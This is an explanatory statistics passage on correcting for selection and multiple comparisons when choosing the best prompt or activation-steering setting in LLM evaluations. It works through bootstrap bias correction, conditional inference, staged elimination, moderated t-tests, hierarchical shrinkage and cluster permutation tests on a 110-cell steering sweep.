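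Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a method for prompt searches called SIREN in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After the search, SIREN fixes a shortlist of candidates and takes a new pool of items that the search never used. It splits this pool many times, each time using one part to set a weight for each candidate and the other to measure the weighted average score. A bootstrap then reweights the items, not the splits, because splitting the same items again adds no information about the wider population. In tests on eleven open models, reporting results this way sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

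SIREN takes a weighted average over the shortlisted candidates, so it does not estimate the effect of the winner alone. The weights are proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is a candidate's score between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is 1 in the main experiments. A candidate with 80% accuracy therefore gets only 1.22 times the weight of one with 60%, and the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A smaller $\tau$ would put more weight on the winner, but the method's guarantees require a smooth rule and do not automatically cover taking the highest score.

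### Estimating the bias by resampling

Another approach is to choose the winner on the full data, estimate the bias and subtract it. To estimate the bias, Xu and colleagues randomly sample tasks from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, taking fewer than it contains (268 for the 500-task SWE-bench Verified). They find the winner on this sample and record how much its score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and multiply by $\sqrt{268/500}$, because scores on the full benchmark are less noisy. Each sample includes every model's result on a chosen task, which preserves the correlations between models.

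The correction method was tested by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

The theory behind this correction requires many items, and like other bootstrap methods it would be unreliable with five prompts.

Xu and colleagues also give a rule for planning. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so a benchmark designer can choose enough items to make it acceptably small. In the steering example, if steering had no effect in any cell, keeping the expected bias below 0.1 points would take about 840 prompts per cell with independent cells, or 420 with a correlation of 0.5 between cells.

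### Confidence intervals for the winner

The economics paper *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) constructs intervals that use all the data both to choose the winner and to estimate its effect. Its *conditional* method uses the fact that the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up. If the scores are independent, the winner's score follows a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The method finds the true effects compatible with the observed score under this truncated curve.

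Suppose the best cell shows +1.4, and treat the standard error of 0.51 as known and the cells as independent. The result depends on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +1.4 | +0.3 to +2.4 |
| +1.2 | +0.6 | −3.4 to +2.3 |

The ordinary interval would be +0.4 to +2.4 whether the best cell leads by a lot or a little. The correction hardly changes anything when the lead is large, but when the lead is small it cuts the estimate by more than half and makes the interval almost useless. The best cells in a sweep with 110 entries will usually be close together.

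Andrews and colleagues' *hybrid* method limits this problem. It first builds a wide interval that allows for every possible winner, as a Bonferroni correction would, and then applies the conditional method, assuming that this interval contains the true effect. The final interval is never longer than the first. In their simulations with 10 and 50 options, hybrid intervals were typically shorter than intervals that allow for every winner equally.

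The correction can be large in practice. When Andrews and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on how matching donations affects charitable giving, their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer fell below the conventional confidence interval.

Later work finds drawbacks in the hybrid method too. According to *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), the hybrid intervals vary a lot from one dataset to the next and get longer as the number of candidates grows. Berman and colleagues found them wider than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a method that corrects mainly for the options close enough to the top to have won, and allows any correlation between them.

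That method would hardly help with five prompts per cell. In the method's simplest form, the lower end of its interval improves on Bonferroni's only if some option trails the winner by more than four times the half-width of the Bonferroni interval. In the steering example, that is more than 7 points on a 1-to-10 scale. With 64 prompts per cell, the required gap falls to about 2 points, so cells where steering had ruined the text would no longer count fully against the winner.

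A hybrid interval covers the true effect 95% of the time on average over all the cells that might win. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that this is not enough for a claim about a particular winner. For example, a researcher who recommends layer 17 at strength 3 may want 95% coverage among the sweeps in which that cell wins. Their method achieves this by adding a little randomness to the choice of winner. In their first example, purely conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs, and Zrnic and Fithian's intervals did not reach 95% coverage for a given winner.

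All of these calculations need good estimates of how noisy each cell is, and most also use the correlations between cells. A sweep of 110 cells has 6,105 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from five prompts.

### Sets of possible winners

Someone looking for the best cell can report every cell that the data cannot rule out as the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* finds such sets for models with a method called *multiple comparisons with the best*, which compares each option with the others. In its tests, the sets included the true best model at least 95% of the time, but they contained between 8 and 35 models.

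In the steering example, such a set would include almost the whole grid. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 0.51. Even with large-sample thresholds, the researcher could exclude only cells that trail the leader by at least about 1.7 points, and the proper thresholds for five prompts are several times stricter. The set is still useful because it keeps her from calling one layer special when dozens of others could be just as good.

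### Screening on five prompts and confirming on new ones

Five prompts per cell can be enough to choose a candidate, provided the researcher measures its effect on new prompts. After the full sweep, she tests only the best cell on the new prompts, so she doesn't need to correct for the other 109 cells.

Detecting a true effect of 0.4 with 80% power takes 66 new prompts, so the whole procedure needs $550 + 66 = 616$ steered answers, compared with 17,600 for the full sweep with a Bonferroni correction.

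The weak point is the first step. Suppose one cell has a true effect of +0.4 and the other 109 have none. The good cell has to beat the luckiest of the others, which will typically show about +0.9 or +1.3. The probability that it wins is

$$\int \phi(x - \delta')\,\Phi(x)^{109}\,dx$$

where $\delta'$ is 0.4 divided by the part of the standard error that the cells do not share. This comes to about 5% for independent cells and 9% with a correlation of 0.5. Choosing at random would succeed 0.9% of the time. With ten prompts instead of five, the 9% rises only to 19%.

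Since the second step has 80% power, the researcher has only a 4% to 7% chance of finding and confirming the good cell. A non-significant result therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the vector works somewhere in the grid. A significant gain is more informative, because a useless cell shows one on new prompts only 2.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, about three in four significant gains would come from the good cell.

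The screen is more likely to pick a cell where the vector works if there are several such cells. With ten instead of one, it would pick one of them 39% of the time if the cells were independent and 57% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. Large effects are also easy to find. The screen would pick a single cell with a true effect of +2 about 90% of the time, even with independent cells.

### Staged elimination

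A better plan for small effects is to eliminate cells gradually and spend more prompts on those that remain. The researcher scores all the cells on a modest number of prompts, keeps the best ones, scores those on new prompts, and finally confirms a single winner. The table shows one such plan, assuming one cell with a true effect of +0.4, 109 useless cells and a correlation of 0.5:

| Round | Cells | New prompts | Steered answers | Chance that the good cell passes |
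|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best 20 | 110 | 20 | 2,200 | 90% |
| Keep the best 1 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 96% |
| Confirm | 1 | 66 | 66 | 80% |

The plan has about a 69% chance of finding and confirming the good cell, or 46% if the cells are independent. It takes 3,466 steered answers and 146 baseline ones, more than five times as many as the five-prompt screen but only a fifth as many as the full corrected sweep. It is about ten times as likely to succeed as the five-prompt screen.

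It works because a good cell only has to finish in the top 20 of 110 in the first round, which is much easier than coming first. The later prompts then go to cells that still have a realistic chance, whereas the original sweep would have used most of them on cells that were already far behind.

Ranking the 20 survivors on all 80 prompts they have answered makes the second round more accurate. The final estimate has to use only the last 66 prompts, because the earlier scores include the luck that helped the cell survive.

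She should also decide beforehand how many finalists to confirm. If two or three cells are nearly tied after the second round, she can test them all on the final prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of finalists. But if she tests only the winner, finds no significant effect and then tests the runner-up on the same prompts at the full 5% level, she is running another small sweep, and her overall false-positive rate can exceed 5%.

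## Can the rest of the grid make up for having few items?

Staged elimination takes thousands of new answers, but a researcher who has scored 110 cells on five prompts each already has 550 steered answers. The answers from other cells help in judging any one cell, mostly by showing how noisy the scores are and whether a gain fits a pattern across layers and strengths.

### Pooling the estimate of the noise

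If $\sigma_d$ is the same in every cell, the researcher can average the 110 sample variances and use the result for all of the cells, instead of estimating $\sigma_d$ from five differences each time. Each cell contributes 4 degrees of freedom, which suggests a total of 440 and a critical value of 1.97 instead of 2.78.

The real gain is smaller because the cells share prompts and baseline answers. If the differences in two cells have a correlation of $\rho$ and follow normal distributions, their sample variances have a correlation of $\rho^2$. Averaging $m$ of them then gives roughly

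$$\text{df} = \frac{n-1}{1/m + (1 - 1/m)\,\rho^2}$$

| Correlation between cells | Degrees of freedom from 110 cells | Critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 1.97 |
| 0.28 | 46 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.12 |
| 0.72 | 8 | 2.32 |

A larger grid would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited cells would give only 16 degrees of freedom.

Still, 16 degrees of freedom are much better than 4. If the pooled variance were also 1.3, the example's confidence interval would narrow from [−1.0, +1.8] to [−0.7, +1.5]. The benefit is greater at strict significance thresholds. With a Bonferroni correction for 110 cells, the mean gain needed for significance would fall from 5.4 points to about 2.3.

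Pooling fails when the variance differs between cells, and strong steering can easily cause this. Suppose the true variance is 1 at the four lower strengths and 4 at a strength of 10. The pooled variance is 1.6, which is too low for the 22 cells at strength 10. If steering has no average effect, about 21% of those cells would be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1% of the others. Most false positives would therefore come from the cells where the text is most likely to degenerate.

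The researcher can avoid this by pooling only cells with the same strength. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging over 22 layers gives about 14 degrees of freedom, almost as many as averaging over the whole grid.

### The moderated t-test

Biologists met this problem when they began to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once in only a few samples. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, developed a compromise between a separate variance for each gene and one variance for all of them. In the notation of the steering example, the variance for cell $j$ becomes

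$$\tilde{s}_j^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + (n-1)s_j^2}{d_0 + n - 1}, \qquad \tilde{t}_j = \frac{\bar{d}_j}{\tilde{s}_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_0^2$ is a typical variance across the grid, and $d_0$ is the number of degrees of freedom it counts for. The *moderated t-statistic*, $\tilde{t}_j$, has $d_0 + n - 1$ degrees of freedom. Smyth estimates $s_0^2$ and $d_0$ from the data. If the sample variances differ much more than chance would explain, $d_0$ is small and each gene's variance estimate stays close to its own sample variance. If they differ no more than chance would explain, $d_0$ is infinite and every gene's variance estimate is $s_0^2$.

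The method is most useful for cells whose differences happen to lie close together. In an earlier example, four prompts gained one point and the fifth stayed the same, which gave a $t$ of 4.0 and a p-value of 0.016. With $s_0^2 = 1.3$ and $d_0 = 4$, the moderated variance is 0.75 instead of 0.2, so $t$ falls to 2.1 and the p-value rises to 0.07. If all five prompts gain one point, the ordinary $t$ is infinite, but the moderated $t$ is 2.8, with a p-value of 0.024.

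Smyth tested the method on zebrafish with a mutation in the gene BMP2, using four samples. The measurements included two copies of BMP2 and two of Dlx3, a gene that BMP2 is known to affect. The moderated test ranked these four first, but ranking by the ordinary t-test or by the size of the change did not. Another gene had an ordinary $t$ of 39, the highest among the top 30, but ranked 16th under the moderated test.

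In Smyth's simulations, with 15,000 genes and 4 degrees of freedom per gene (as five prompts would give), the moderated test improved the ranking modestly. When the true variances were moderately different, a gene with a real effect ranked above one without 75.9% of the time under the moderated test, compared with 74.8% under both the ordinary t-test and ranking by the size of the change. When the variances were nearly equal, ranking by size did as well as the moderated test, at 77.1%. So choosing the cell with the highest mean is reasonable if all cells are about equally noisy.

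The method assumes that the estimates for different genes are independent, which Smyth says is not necessarily realistic. In a sweep, shared prompts make the sample variances more alike than they would be if they were independent. The estimate of $d_0$ is then too high, so the test uses more degrees of freedom than the data provide.

Moderation can also make a very noisy cell look significant by pulling its variance down. *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies* describes an option to shrink unusually large variances less in limma, the software package that implements Smyth's method. Limma can also pull variances towards a trend instead of a single value, so a researcher running a sweep could use a trend over steering strengths.

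*MSstatsPTM*, which describes a tool for measuring changes in proteins, points out that this approach improves only the estimate of variation. The example cell's mean difference is still +0.4.

### Pulling each cell towards the grid mean

A *hierarchical model* also adjusts the means. In its simplest form, it assumes that the true effects of the cells follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. The estimate for each cell then moves towards the grid mean, which is called *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*:

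$$\hat{\theta}_j = \bar{d}_{\text{grid}} + w\,(\bar{d}_j - \bar{d}_{\text{grid}}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

The weight $w$ depends on $v$, the part of the noise variance that a cell does not share with the others. In the steering example, the squared standard error is 0.26, so with a correlation of 0.5 between cells, $v$ is 0.13.

To estimate $\tau^2$, the researcher subtracts $v$ from the variance of the 110 observed means. If that variance is 0.22, $\tau^2$ is 0.09, so the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the weight is 0.41. The table shows the shrunken estimates for three cells when the grid mean is +0.1, along with the results for a smaller and a larger $\tau$:

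| Observed mean difference | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

If the model is right, shrinkage also removes the winner's curse on average. But it cannot remove the noise that all the cells share, because that noise also moves the grid mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the shared noise has a standard deviation of 0.36 points. So even if all the variances are known exactly, the cell that scored +1.4 has an estimate of about +0.6, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +1.5.

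The model has to include this shared noise, for example through a separate term for each prompt. Treating the 550 differences as independent would give a standard error of about 0.05 for the grid mean, when the correct value is 0.36. Using 0.05, the 95% interval for the average effect of a useless vector would exclude zero in about four sweeps out of five.

### Whether shrinkage replaces corrections for multiple tests

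Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that a good hierarchical model usually makes corrections such as Bonferroni unnecessary. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's sign or magnitude wrong. A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals around noisy estimates but leaves the estimates unchanged. A hierarchical model moves the estimates closer together, so differences between cells look smaller and false claims become less likely, with less loss of power than under Bonferroni.

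The paper's main example is a program that provided home visits and child care for premature and low-birthweight infants at eight sites. The effect on test scores was significant at seven sites without a correction, six after controlling the false discovery rate, and five after a Bonferroni correction. The hierarchical model instead moves each site's estimate towards the overall effect, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest.

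Gelman (2008) told a reader of his blog that people who do not use partial pooling have to worry about multiple comparisons. Ogle et al. (2019) note that hierarchical Bayesian methods have no clear procedure for multiple tests, although partial pooling may make one unnecessary.

The argument depends on the assumed distribution of effects, and Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more on the model. Suppose steering has a true effect of +2 in one cell and no effect in the other 109. The variance of the true effects is 0.036, so the weight on each cell's own score is 0.22. If the cell where steering works scores exactly +2, a model that assumes normally distributed effects shrinks it to about +0.45, and the researcher will probably overlook it.

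A model in which most effects are zero would do much better here. If we assume that one cell in 110 has an effect and that such effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the model leaves the estimate at about +1.9. Smyth uses this kind of mixture model to calculate the odds that a gene has a real effect, but finds that the share of genes with real effects is hard to estimate, even with thousands of genes. He suggests choosing a small value such as 1%. The researcher would have to make a similar choice, and with five prompts that choice could determine the result.

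Moving every estimate towards a single grid mean is also a poor choice if effects depend on strength. Gelman and colleagues recommend adding predictors to the model, so that each estimate moves towards the value expected for groups like it. In a sweep, the obvious predictors are layer and strength.

### Testing for a trend over strengths

If the vector works, a higher strength should usually have a larger effect. To test this, the researcher can average each prompt's scores over the 22 layers at each strength and fit a line through the five averages. This gives one slope per prompt, and she runs a t-test on the slopes.

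Suppose the slopes are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12, 0.00 and 0.08 points per unit of strength. Their mean is 0.072, a gain of about 0.65 points between strengths 1 and 10. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.025. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for 110 cells if she planned it before seeing the scores. If she instead looks for the layer with the steepest slope, she has 22 chances to find a steep one by luck.

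The slope also does not depend on the baseline answers, because an unlucky baseline score on a prompt shifts all the differences for that prompt by the same amount.

The main risk is that the effect rises and then falls as strength increases. If the true average gains are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −2.0 points at strengths 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, the fitted slope is −0.32. Steering would then appear to lower the score, although it raises it at every strength except the highest. The researcher could limit the test to strengths at which the text stays fluent, but she has to choose that range without looking at the behavior scores.

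### Testing clusters of neighboring cells

An effect may also persist across adjacent layers and strengths. Eric Maris and Robert Oostenveld developed the *cluster-based permutation test* in 2007 for recordings of brain activity, where a real response usually spans several neighboring sensors and time points.

Suppose the researcher has eight prompts, so the critical value for a single cell is 2.36, and part of the grid has these values of $t$:

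| Layer | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 17 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Five adjacent cells exceed 2.36, and their values add up to 15.8. The researcher then reverses the signs of whole prompts, as in the maximum-statistic test, and records the largest cluster total in the grid each time. Eight prompts allow 256 combinations of signs. If 10 of them give a total at least as far from zero as 15.8, the p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. None of the five cells would be significant on its own after a Bonferroni correction.

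With five prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is again 0.0625, however large the cluster.

A patch of high scores on a chart of the grid is weaker evidence than it looks because neighboring cells share noise as well as effects. The permutation test accounts for this shared noise, unlike a count of the cells in the patch.

A significant cluster is evidence that steering has an effect somewhere in the grid, but it does not establish an effect in any particular cell. The cluster's edges depend on the cutoff, which the researcher should fix in advance. If layer 16 is in the cluster and layer 14 is not, she still cannot conclude that layer 16 is better. If the vector works at only one layer, the cluster may be too small to be significant.

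### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

Two government institutes have recently proposed statistical models of this kind for evaluating AI systems. Keller and colleagues use *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate a language model's ability and the difficulty of each question together, and tested them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, with similar estimates, but required more assumptions about the data.

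The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On a test of logical fallacies, they answered each question less consistently, but their scores varied less between questions. Asking the same questions more times would therefore help more on the fallacies test.

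This approach does not solve the problem of very small tests. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues cover only right-or-wrong scores and say that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method (one that does not use priors).

The UK AI Security Institute is more optimistic. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a hierarchical Bayesian method and software for AI evaluations. They say it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because a low score on one reasoning test also informs the estimate for another. They also say it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything in a single model.

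Their worked comparisons of benchmarks use between 257 and 3,498 questions per test, so they are not evidence about tests with five. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* uses the same software and tests how estimates change with the amount of data. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, its estimates of the effects of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that accounts for clusters. This stability does not prove that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

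The prior would matter a lot in a small sweep. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues assume that differences between groups are probably around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. With a spread of 0.1, the estimate for a group with 1,000 questions would keep about 71% of its observed distance from the overall mean, while the estimate for a cell with five pass/fail prompts would keep about 1%.

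One of their rules would be misleading with so few prompts. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. In the steering example, with flat priors, the interval for the mean score runs from 3.0 to 7.0 for the baseline and from 2.8 to 8.0 for the steered model. The two would therefore count as equivalent, although the paired differences are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 1.8.

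Partial pooling is more convincing when the data cover many different tasks. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) reduced the error in comparing two classifiers by analyzing their results on many datasets together. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates how often an AI system succeeds at least once in several attempts. Its estimates from five trials per task closely followed those from 80. Five trials are enough there because the method estimates how success rates vary across a collection of tasks, whereas a sweep has many cells but only one small collection of prompts.

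### Five prompts in every cell

The average effect over the whole grid shows how little the other cells can add. For each prompt, the researcher averages the differences in all 110 cells, which leaves five numbers. Suppose steering affects a given prompt in the same way in every cell. Under the variances assumed earlier, the standard error of the grid average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 + 0.36 + 0.36/110}{5}} \approx 0.43$$

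compared with 0.51 for a single cell. Averaging almost eliminates the randomness in the steered answers. The randomness in the baseline answers (0.36) remains, and so do the differences in the effect between prompts (0.58). The t-test on the five averages has 4 degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 2.78 again. Using 550 steered answers instead of five narrows the interval only from ±1.4 points to ±1.2. More baseline answers would help a little, but the standard error could not fall below 0.34.

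The grid average would be more precise if each cell's effects on the prompts were unrelated to those of the other cells, but five prompts are too few to show how close this is to the truth. A hierarchical model can include a term for how the effect varies between prompts, but that variation must be estimated from only five prompts.

The choice of five prompts could therefore shift the results across the whole grid. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining steering with a written instruction made three models follow organizational values more often in 800 workplace scenarios. Compliance improved for most values, especially those the models had followed least, but fell for a few, including reliability in two of the models. If all five prompts were about reliability, such a method could look harmful at every layer and strength.

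The researcher could give each layer its own five prompts. The sweep would still use 550 steered answers, but it would cover 110 prompts and need 105 more baseline answers. On the same assumptions, the standard error of the grid average would fall from 0.43 to about 0.10. However, layers would no longer share prompts, so the standard error of the difference between two layers at the same strength would rise from 0.38 to 0.72.
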